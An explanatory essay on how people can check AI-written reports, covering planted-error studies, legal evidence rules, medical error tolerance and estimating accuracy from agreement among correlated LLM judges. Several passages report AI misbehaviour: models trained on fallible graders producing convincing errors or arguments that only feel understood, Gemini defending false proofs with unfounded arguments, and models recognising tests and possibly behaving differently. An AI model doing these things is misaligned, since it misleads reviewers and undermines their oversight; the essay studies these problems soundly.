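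A single AI-written report can be too much to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and one difficult claim can take hours to check. The specialists were PhD students who had each published as first author in their field. They wrote the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident checking.

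The researchers took 40 important or risky claims from each report and hid among them other claims that they already knew to be right or wrong. Most of the hidden claims were sentences the researchers had made wrong, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew about the hidden test and knew that their full pay depended on passing it.

The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them had been altered and were wrong. The students caught between 64 and 87 of those 120, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly.

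The study shows that specialists struggle to check long reports, but not that AI-written reports are harder to check than human-written ones. The researchers planted the errors themselves and did not run the same test on reports by people. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, reviewers of human-written papers caught a smaller share of the planted errors, but they had to search whole papers, while the students in this study judged one claim at a time.

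AI can help with the volume by doing more of the checking too. When Huang and colleagues showed the students verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, the students' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, though some of this improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers that human reviewers had already accepted. Human experts confirmed 263 of them and considered 86 substantive.

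AI checkers can miss deeper errors. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested models on economics papers with incorrect proofs, and none concluded without help that the results were wrong. Google's Gemini at first endorsed the proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. The models were much more useful once a person suspected where the flaw was. Newer models may do better.

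Another response is to ask the machine for fewer answers. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that certainty matters far more than quantity in mathematics, and gives the example of an AI system that writes only ten papers a year but includes a formally verified proof with each.

### Arguments that nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that as AI systems become more capable, they might solve problems with concepts that no person has, or with rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. If people can't follow the argument, they can't find errors in it.

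Goedecke (2026) notes in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that a chess program on a phone can beat the world's best players, and that many computer moves are basically incomprehensible to people. People can still tell that the program is good because they can see who won. Similarly, a mathematician can accept a theorem without following its proof if Lean has checked it. Someone judging the pension forecast has neither a clear result nor a proof checker to rely on.

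People already rely on arguments that they can't follow, but the foundation officer can at least question mathematicians who understand the proof. If no one can follow an AI's argument, the officer has no such experts to question.

People may eventually understand AI arguments that they can't follow at first. Goedecke points out that top chess players have learned from computers, and expects mathematicians to develop human versions of AI proofs, helped by knowing in advance that the result is true. They can know this only if they can establish the result some other way. Otherwise, if they fail to reconstruct an argument, they may not know whether it is too hard or wrong.

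### When polish becomes cheap

People who can't check an answer often look for signs that its author is competent, such as fluent writing, technical vocabulary and evidence of hard work. These signs are informative only if they appear more often in good work than in bad work. If AI assistance makes almost every paper well written, good writing no longer helps readers tell strong papers from weak ones.

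*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with better peer-review outcomes in papers written without AI, but with worse outcomes in AI-assisted papers. One possible explanation is that authors with less to report leave more of the writing to the model. A reader who still treats complex prose as a sign of quality would then judge AI-assisted papers less accurately than one who ignores complexity.

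A lack of careless mistakes is also less informative than it used to be. Reviewers could once take many small slips in a paper as a sign that its author might have been careless about larger matters. *K2-Horizon* notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so their papers can read well and still have a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

Effort also used to be a sign of sincerity, since someone who spent six years on a three-hundred-page proof probably believed it and had gone over it many times. A model can write a proof of that length without anyone spending years on it or believing it. *The Shape of Math To Come* quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels far less motivated to read an AI-written paper carefully because it was generated to be plausible rather than written by someone who believes it is true.

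Goedecke argues that famous open problems gave outsiders a way to recognise good mathematicians, since solving one usually required new ideas. If an AI system can solve such a problem without producing ideas that people can use, its solution still settles the problem but gives outsiders weaker evidence of insight. Goedecke is unsure whether AI systems lack such ideas.

The loss of these signs affects human answers too. A consultant's polished memo on pension reform is now weaker evidence of competence, because a model may have written it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* suggests that editors may respond by relying more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would give authors at famous institutions an advantage that has little to do with the work under review, and would hurt capable newcomers whom AI has helped to write better.

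### Which difficulties could better training remove?

Training with graders who make mistakes pushes models to produce convincing errors. When Wen and colleagues trained their models directly on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This kind of training requires an answer key or an automatic check. Mathematics often has one, and some results there are encouraging. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result, although some of the assessments were less thorough than others.

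Better grading would not remove the other difficulties. Copies of one model will share its mistakes however well developers train it, although using several models with different training could help. The volume of work and the loss of surface signs result from the machine's speed and low cost. Ten thousand economists writing pension forecasts would also produce more than a government could read, but they would take far longer and cost far more. Any system that works differently from a human mind is likely to make unfamiliar mistakes, though training can remove particular ones once somebody has found them.

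Any system much more capable than its human judges is likely to give arguments that people can't understand. Developers could train models to give only arguments that people can follow, but someone would have to grade whether people had followed them. If the graders rely on their own sense of having understood, the model may learn to give bad arguments that make them feel they have understood.

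## Is the difference between human and AI answers real, or a result of closer scrutiny?

Suppose a journal finds serious errors in 5% of the papers that people write and in 9% of the papers that AI systems write. An editor might conclude that the AI papers are less reliable. But if the editor distrusts AI, the reviewers may have gone through the AI papers line by line and skimmed the others, and the gap may come from the checking. Anyone comparing the two has to separate four things:

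- Error rate: how often the answers are wrong.
- Ease of detection: what share of the errors a judge finds with a given amount of effort.
- Scrutiny: how much time, skill and suspicion the judge actually brings.
- Accountability: who answers for a mistake, and what it costs them.

The reasons for thinking that AI errors are harder to catch, such as training for human approval, don't show that AI systems are wrong more often than people.

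### What an error count leaves out

Suppose 20% of human papers contain a serious error and light review finds a quarter of those errors. Then 5% of human papers look faulty. If 12% of AI papers contain a serious error and close review finds three quarters of those errors, 9% of AI papers look faulty. The AI papers look faulty almost twice as often as the human papers, although they contain serious errors only 60% as often. The table gives the share of papers that would look faulty under each kind of review.

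| | Light review | Close review |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers (20% contain an error) | 5% | 15% |
| AI papers (12% contain an error) | 3% | 9% |

Within either column, the AI papers come out ahead. The editor went wrong by comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one.

Giving both sources the same scrutiny would correct the comparison in this example, but not in every case. Suppose 15% of human papers and 15% of AI papers contain an error, and the same reviewers spend the same time on each. If they find 60% of the human errors but only 20% of the AI errors, 9% of human papers and 3% of AI papers will look faulty, and the journal will wrongly conclude that AI papers are a third as likely to contain an error. This mistake may be more dangerous than the editor's, because nobody has a reason to complain about it.

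Reviewers also fault sound work, especially if it is unfamiliar. If *e* is the share of papers with an error, *d* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound papers that they wrongly fault, the share that look faulty is

F = e·d + (1 − e)·f

If e = 12%, d = 75% and f = 5%, then F is 9% + 4.4%, or 13.4%. The journal sees only F, which isn't enough to work out e, d and f. If it also knew d and f, it could calculate the error rate as e = (F − f)/(d − f).

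Accountability can affect every number in the formula, even though it isn't one of them. An economist who might lose clients over a bad pension forecast has a reason to look for mistakes before handing it in. A ministry that generates its own forecast with a language model may have nobody else to blame, so it might sensibly check that forecast more closely than the economist's, even if the two were equally accurate.

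A low count may also mean that nobody looked. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey of American federal judges about deepfakes, convincing fabrications made with AI. Of 931 judges who replied, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that this count can't include fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, prosecutors got an indictment using fabricated audiovisual material from an informant, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

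### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Philosophers have mostly discussed unequal scrutiny in terms of transparency, meaning how well outsiders can tell why a decision was made. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. For example, a recruiter can explain afterwards why one candidate got the job, but the explanation may have little to do with how the recruiter chose.

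Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two steps. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. Hill disputes the second step. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden workings of one person's mind are much like those of another's. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data and with different goals, so an outsider has less idea of what might be hidden inside an AI system than inside a person.

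Hill uses discrimination as one example. Human racism tends to take predictable forms, but an AI system may discriminate in a new way and then give a plausible explanation that hides it. Hill denies that this extra caution is a double standard, because it would also be wrong to entrust decisions to new kinds of people who varied and changed as much as AI systems do. The extra caution might become unnecessary if there were only one kind of AI system and people had watched it behave predictably for a long time.

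Hill gives a good reason to be more careful with unfamiliar systems, but transparency may not be the right remedy, since by Hill's own account a plausible explanation can hide the problem. Testing the system on many cases might reveal more. The similarity of human minds is not always reassuring either, because people who think alike can overlook the same mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations, but accept that it is a double standard. By contrast, the British Psychological Society (BPS) reports on researchers who think such a standard may harm society if it keeps out algorithms that are more accurate than people. The BPS stresses that someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate at the task in question.

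Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks these comparisons wrongly set AI against ordinary human reasoners, who can usually explain themselves to others, rather than specialists, who often can't. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning fully, but can still reasonably defer to the doctor. Ross suggests that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and that opaque AI may be acceptable if they can establish its trustworthiness another way.

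The comparison is weaker where nobody understands the system. Ross accepts that for very complex models, even the engineers may not understand how each piece of data affected the result. This matters because a system may discriminate by race even after its developers remove race from the data, for instance by combining applicants' postcodes with the universities they attended.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) turns from individual experts to the institutions around them. When a hospital lets a surgeon operate, it relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw permission. It doesn't need a theory of the surgeon's mind. The paper proposes governing AI in the same way and calls this "calibrated verification", though in the terms used here it is closer to validation, since it concerns whether a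 system is fit for a particular use.

The proposal has six requirements. Permission must cover a defined use, and outsiders must be able to check the system's results independently. Someone must monitor the system after release. A named party must be accountable, people affected must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each requirement scores 1 if the documentation shows that it is met and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a system with excellent test results but no route of appeal scores 0.

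Konrad and colleagues don't dismiss research on models' internal workings, but they give an example of its limits. In one clinical setting, a model's internal workings registered a hazard 53 percentage points better than its output reflected it, so knowing that the information was inside the model did not make its answers safe.

Comparing how institutions treat people and AI shows gaps in the treatment of AI. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for a forward-looking study of performance after release. But institutions have often failed to test people properly too, so a common standard might require more evidence about both.

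AI models also pose a problem for examiners because they might behave differently when they recognise a test. In a test that Konrad and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of evaluations from records of real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Surgeons also know when they are sitting an exam, which is one reason to monitor their operations afterwards. The same reason applies to monitoring AI models in real use.

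### A rule for evidence from machines

American courts have tried to write a common standard for human and AI evidence into law. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering a human expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI tool, the party must show that the tool is reliable too.

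The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No evidence rule directly forbids such testimony. Proposed Rule 707 would address this by applying the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

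Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, and the comment period ended in February 2026. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and recommended no action for now, its chair reported in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. In June the senior committee sent it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

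Objectors disagreed about what was wrong with the proposed rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department said existing rules already cover AI evidence and there are few problems to solve. Trial lawyers warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. If the lawyers are right, few problems may be known because people rarely check. Other critics feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, or that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require.

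The revised draft keeps the four requirements but would ordinarily require a party to bring a human expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

Lawyers can't cross-examine a program, which is one reason to insist on a human expert. In *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, Williams (2026) treats this as a basic difference between human and AI experts, and recommends requiring transparency and detailed records of how people used the AI. LCJ, a group of lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to question.

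Cross-examination can reveal what a witness assumed, but it measures error rates poorly. Fingerprint examiners answered lawyers' questions for decades before tests showed how often they were wrong. If a system has done well on a large, independent set of similar cases, a court may learn more from those results than from an expert's account of how the system works. The revised draft gives such tests a smaller role than they seem to deserve.

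### How many mistakes will people tolerate?

Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI system to read knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and it misclassified the first patient. The team that installed it was surprised by how sceptical its own members became. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked staff in the radiology department what error rate they would accept from people and from AI on this task (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). The 44 respondents accepted, on average, 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

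Human and AI readers made errors at about the same rate. The AI system had an error rate of 13% in an earlier validation study, and people had rates of 10% to 14% compared with experts. The staff would therefore have tolerated a fairly typical human reader but required the AI system to make about half as many mistakes.

The survey was small and informal. The respondents all came from one department and included secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the question about people first. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded as an outlier one respondent who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would change the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, shrinking the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

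Larger surveys have found similar results. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted AI that screens for disease to be better than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of AI that helps specialists diagnose. Among radiologists and radiation oncologists, 21.7% wanted a screening system to outperform the best specialist. Many practising specialists would not themselves meet the better-than-average standard, and nearly all would fall short of the stricter one.

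In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women in Sweden were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they thought it was human to make mistakes and expected technology to work. Two of them gave a different reason, that a fault in an AI system could affect many patients in the same way.

That second reason would justify a stricter standard in some settings. A second radiologist will catch some of the cancers the first one missed, but an unchanging program run a second time will miss the same cancers again. A hospital might therefore demand a lower error rate from a program working alone than from each of two radiologists reading the same scans. It could also pair the program with a human reader, or with a program that makes different mistakes.

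*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis to study the preferences of people with this eye condition. Patients ranked imaginary services that differed in several ways, and researchers worked out how much each feature mattered. Patients cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader check the result. Whether a person or an AI system made the decision seemed to matter little, and which of them did the checking made almost no difference. Several patients wrote that hospitals should not use AI at all, but the rankings as a whole didn't reflect this.

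The two studies may disagree partly because they asked the question differently. The Copenhagen staff had to give one number for people and another for AI, which invites a comparison. The eye patients had to weigh the use of AI against accuracy and other things they wanted. Neither study shows how carefully anyone would check a real answer.

A more direct test is to give two groups of readers the same text, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI system did. Any difference in how they treat it must then come from the label or from chance. But if the readers who think it is AI-written report more faults, they may be reading more carefully or objecting to things that aren't wrong. To distinguish these, the experimenters need a text whose errors they already know, so they can count correctly identified errors and false alarms separately. Even then, the test would measure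 scrutiny and wouldn't show which source makes more mistakes.

### Comparing the work without the labels

Another approach is to compare human and AI work without showing who produced it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, law and nursing-type office work that people can do on a computer. The tasks took an average of seven hours each. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled human and AI work on 220 of them, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

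This design gives both sources the same judges and the same checking time, but it measures which piece of work the judges prefer, and they may prefer work with a hidden error. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, stood out for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect how its files looked, black squares disappeared from its PDFs and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The squares were easy for judges to see, though some of the gain may have come from better content.

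The judges could also sometimes guess the author, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judges agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. The 47.6% figure counts ties in the model's favour, so judges preferred the model's work less often than that.

The models in that study are more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces the professionals with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which compares human and AI work without being told which is which. This is much cheaper than an hour of an expert's time, but the judge may favor the same styles or miss the same errors as the models it judges. That would give AI work an advantage even in a blind comparison.

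### Auditing the human work

Error counts for human work also rise when it is checked more closely. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* found about 1.4 substantive mistakes per peer-reviewed paper. This doesn't show that people make more mistakes than AI systems, since nobody ran the same check on a matching set of AI papers. But comparing closely audited AI papers with human papers that only passed peer review can't show whether a difference in error counts is real or a result of closer scrutiny.

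Answer keys raise a similar difficulty because the people who write them make mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 40 of them. A model answers 30 of those 40 correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other 10. It also gets 30 of the remaining 960 wrong. The model disagrees with the key on 60 questions, so it scores 94%.

Auditors who want to save time may recheck only those 60 disagreements. They will find that the key was wrong on 30 of them and raise the model's score, which had been too low, to 97%. The new score is slightly higher than the model's true accuracy of 96%, because it still counts as correct the 10 mistakes the model shares with the key. To get the right figure, the auditors would also have to recheck a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree.

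Mammogram readings can be checked because doctors can eventually learn whether the patient had cancer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, recorded who was right when an AI system and a radiologist disagreed. The AI system disagreed with consultants, the most experienced radiologists, in 319 cases. The AI system was right in 174 (55%) and the consultant in 145 (45%). If the hospital had treated its consultants' readings as the correct answers, it would have counted all 319 disagreements as errors by the AI system.

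The consultant and the AI system also tended to make different mistakes. In 157 of the disagreements, the consultant missed a cancer that the AI system found, and in 66 the AI system missed one that the consultant found. The AI system raised 79 false alarms that the consultant avoided, and the consultant raised 17 that the AI system avoided. These figures leave out cases where both were wrong. The balance would change in a group with fewer cancers, because there would be fewer to miss and more chances for a false alarm. Which reader is better depends partly on how a hospital weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

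### Trusting AI too much, or too little

People who report stricter standards for AI in surveys don't always check its answers more closely in practice. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex problem beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. That AI is now several generations old, and a current model might solve the problem, but the danger would remain on tasks just beyond the current model's abilities.

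The Singapore radiologists may have made the opposite mistake. When the AI system disagreed with junior residents, it was right 67% of the time. After seeing its results, the residents' agreement with it rose only from 0.54 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That change is small enough to be due to chance. The residents might have done better by deferring more often, provided they could tell when to do so.

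So people can demand near-perfection from AI in a survey and still accept its answer too readily at work, or ignore it when it is right. The consultants already had an answer and a task to finish, whereas the Copenhagen staff only had to state a number. The evidence doesn't show whether people generally scrutinise AI too much or too little.

### An experiment that would separate the differences

Researchers could measure how much of an apparent difference comes from scrutiny by applying both light and close checking to human and AI answers alike. They would choose questions whose answers they know but the report writers don't, such as the effects of pension reforms in other countries. For each question, one specialist and one AI system would each write a report. The researchers would then plant the same kinds of error in every report, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect or counting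 the same saving twice.

Reviewers would get reports at random, without the authors' names. Some would have half an hour per report and others five hours, regardless of who wrote it. This gives four groups, since both human and AI reports would get either light or close checking. At the end, each reviewer would guess whether a human or an AI wrote each report. If the guesses were no better than chance, the researchers could be fairly confident that they had hidden the authorship.

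If reviewers found fewer planted errors in the AI reports, something about the writing must make them harder to find, since the same kinds of errors were planted in both sets of reports. If the gap disappeared when reviewers had five hours to check, giving them more time would be a practical remedy. Planted errors can't show whether AI systems' own mistakes are harder to find. To test that, a separate team would have to search every report exhaustively, using the known answers, and list the errors that weren't planted. The list would give each source's true error rate, and researchers could check how many of those errors the reviewers had found.

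Another group of reviewers could choose how long to spend on a report randomly labeled as written by a person or an AI system. Comparing their time spent, errors found and false alarms across the two labels would show whether the label changes their scrutiny. The researchers could also tell some reviewers that a named author would answer for any mistakes, which would test the effect of accountability.

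The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 25% from one of 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 330 planted errors in each group. With nine errors in each report, that is about 150 reviews across the four groups. The true number would be higher because one reviewer's successes and failures are not independent. The *BMJ* tested 607 reviewers in its trial of peer review.

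That trial used planted errors, but only in human papers, and the *DeepFact* study hid altered claims only in AI-written reports. In GDPval, the same judges assessed human and AI work with authorship partly hidden, but there were no known errors and only one level of scrutiny. The Singapore study had both human and AI work and known answers, which is enough to compare error rates, but nobody had to find mistakes in a written argument. Planting errors in a sample of GDPval's human and AI work, then varying how long judges have to find them, would fill most of these gaps.

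Such a test would work better for some subjects than others. Researchers could plant a double-counted saving in a pension forecast, but not a wrong assumption about birth rates in 2056. In an argument about what a government owes to people two centuries from now, they could plant a contradiction, but not a moral premise that all the reviewers would recognise as false.

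## Can accuracy be estimated from agreement and consistency alone?

Planting errors in a report requires someone who knows the right answers. A tester who doesn't know them can still record how often answerers agree, if there are several. Doctors have long had this problem with patient records, because observers may record different things about the same patient and nobody can find out who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the right answers.

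The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each observer's error rate. It can start by taking the majority view as the provisional answer to each question, then make a first estimate of the error rates by comparing each observer's answers with the provisional ones. It then revises the provisional answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and uses them to estimate the error rates again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. For yes/no questions, a few lines of algebra show why this can work.

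### Three answerers and no answer key

Suppose two people answer the same yes/no questions with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Assume that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Assume also that each of them is as accurate when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no". They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2p₁p₂

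Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 1 − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 4p₁p₂, which factorises:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

An answerer's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right.

One equation can't determine two accuracies, but a third answerer adds two equations and only one unknown. Suppose the first and second answerers agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then 2a − 1 is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels the second and third answerers' edges and leaves the square of the first's. That square is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first answerer's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The second's edge is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and the third's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

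However, −0.8 also squares to 0.64. Three answerers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three, so the tester has to assume that the answerers are better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ambiguity disappears when there are three or more options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The result also requires independent errors and at least three answerers whose accuracy differs from that of random guessing.

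Rozza and colleagues used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 questions. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, about two points better than the best single model. Weighting the models using the correct answers did not do significantly better. So agreement can help a tester decide which models to trust more, at least in a varied group. It is harder to decide how far to trust any of them, and Rozza and colleagues warn that the reliabilities they estimate may not equal the models' true accuracies.

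### When the answerers share a mistake

Suppose that three models all give the same wrong answer on 30% of the questions, perhaps because they learned the same misconception. On the other 70%, each is 90% accurate, with independent errors. Each model's true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Each pair agrees on all of the first group and on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the second, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 87.4% overall. Then 2a − 1 is 0.748 for every pair, each model's edge appears to be √0.748 ≈ 0.865, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 93%.

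Adding more models would not help. If the models had all been right on that 30% of questions, they would have agreed exactly as often, but their accuracy would have been 93%. No measure of agreement can distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in whether the shared answers are true.

The formula can include an extra term for correlated errors:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4c₁₂

c₁₂ is the share of questions that both answerers get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. In the example, both models are wrong on 30.7% of questions, compared with 0.37² = 13.7% for independent errors, so c₁₂ is 0.17 and the extra term is 0.68. Nearly all of the 0.748 comes from shared mistakes. The correlation is a separate unknown that doesn't follow from the error rates (*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, 2023). With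 three answerers, there are six unknowns (three error rates and three correlations) but only three agreement rates.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three unrelated people are each always right on the easy half of a test and 60% accurate on the hard half. Their true accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree 76% of the time, which the formula converts to an estimated accuracy of 86%.

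*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that advisers may make nearly independent errors if they haven't communicated, as may algorithms that use different design principles or independent sources of information. Language models rarely meet these conditions because they share so much of their training. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that a tester who can't assume independence can only put bounds on the models' accuracy.

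Those bounds can be very wide. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The models in the example disagree on 12.6% of questions, so their average error rate must be at least 6.3%. But if they were wrong every time they agreed, the average would be 93.7%, and the agreement rate alone can't rule that out.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came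 from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum score is 1. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had higher scores, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

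Shared mistakes distort grading when one model judges another, because the judge's own answers serve as an imperfect answer key. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate.

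A panel of judges has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

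where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help, as it was right on 70.7% of the items and a simple majority vote on 72.0%.

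Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as ground truth, and on disputed items the majority may be wrong. Such mistakes can't explain the whole result, because errors were just as correlated on a separate test with definite answers. People did better by the same measure, with ten human answers worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is rough because Kohli drew the ten at random for each item instead of using the same ten people throughout.

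Choosing judges from different companies may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges will both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 4.2% of the time when the correlation is 0.36. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the 4.2% to 3.3%. The actual rate in those tests fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a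 better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

Most of the models in these studies are now at least a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the trend that Kim's and Goel's teams found suggests that the remaining mistakes may be more similar across models. The studies also used short questions, many of them multiple choice, so they don't show how often models share mistakes in thirty-year forecasts or long arguments.

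### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction scores each answerer by how well their answers help predict the answers others give. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. In a set of slides, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four. The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but this leaves out the full turn added by the trip around the large circle. The puzzle's setter got it wrong when it appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam.

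Someone who knows that the answer to the puzzle is four can probably guess that most people will say three, but someone who thinks it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A tester who can't solve the puzzle could therefore ask people to predict each other's answers, and trust those who predict others' answers better than others predict theirs. But people could cheat by predicting honestly while answering the puzzle at random.

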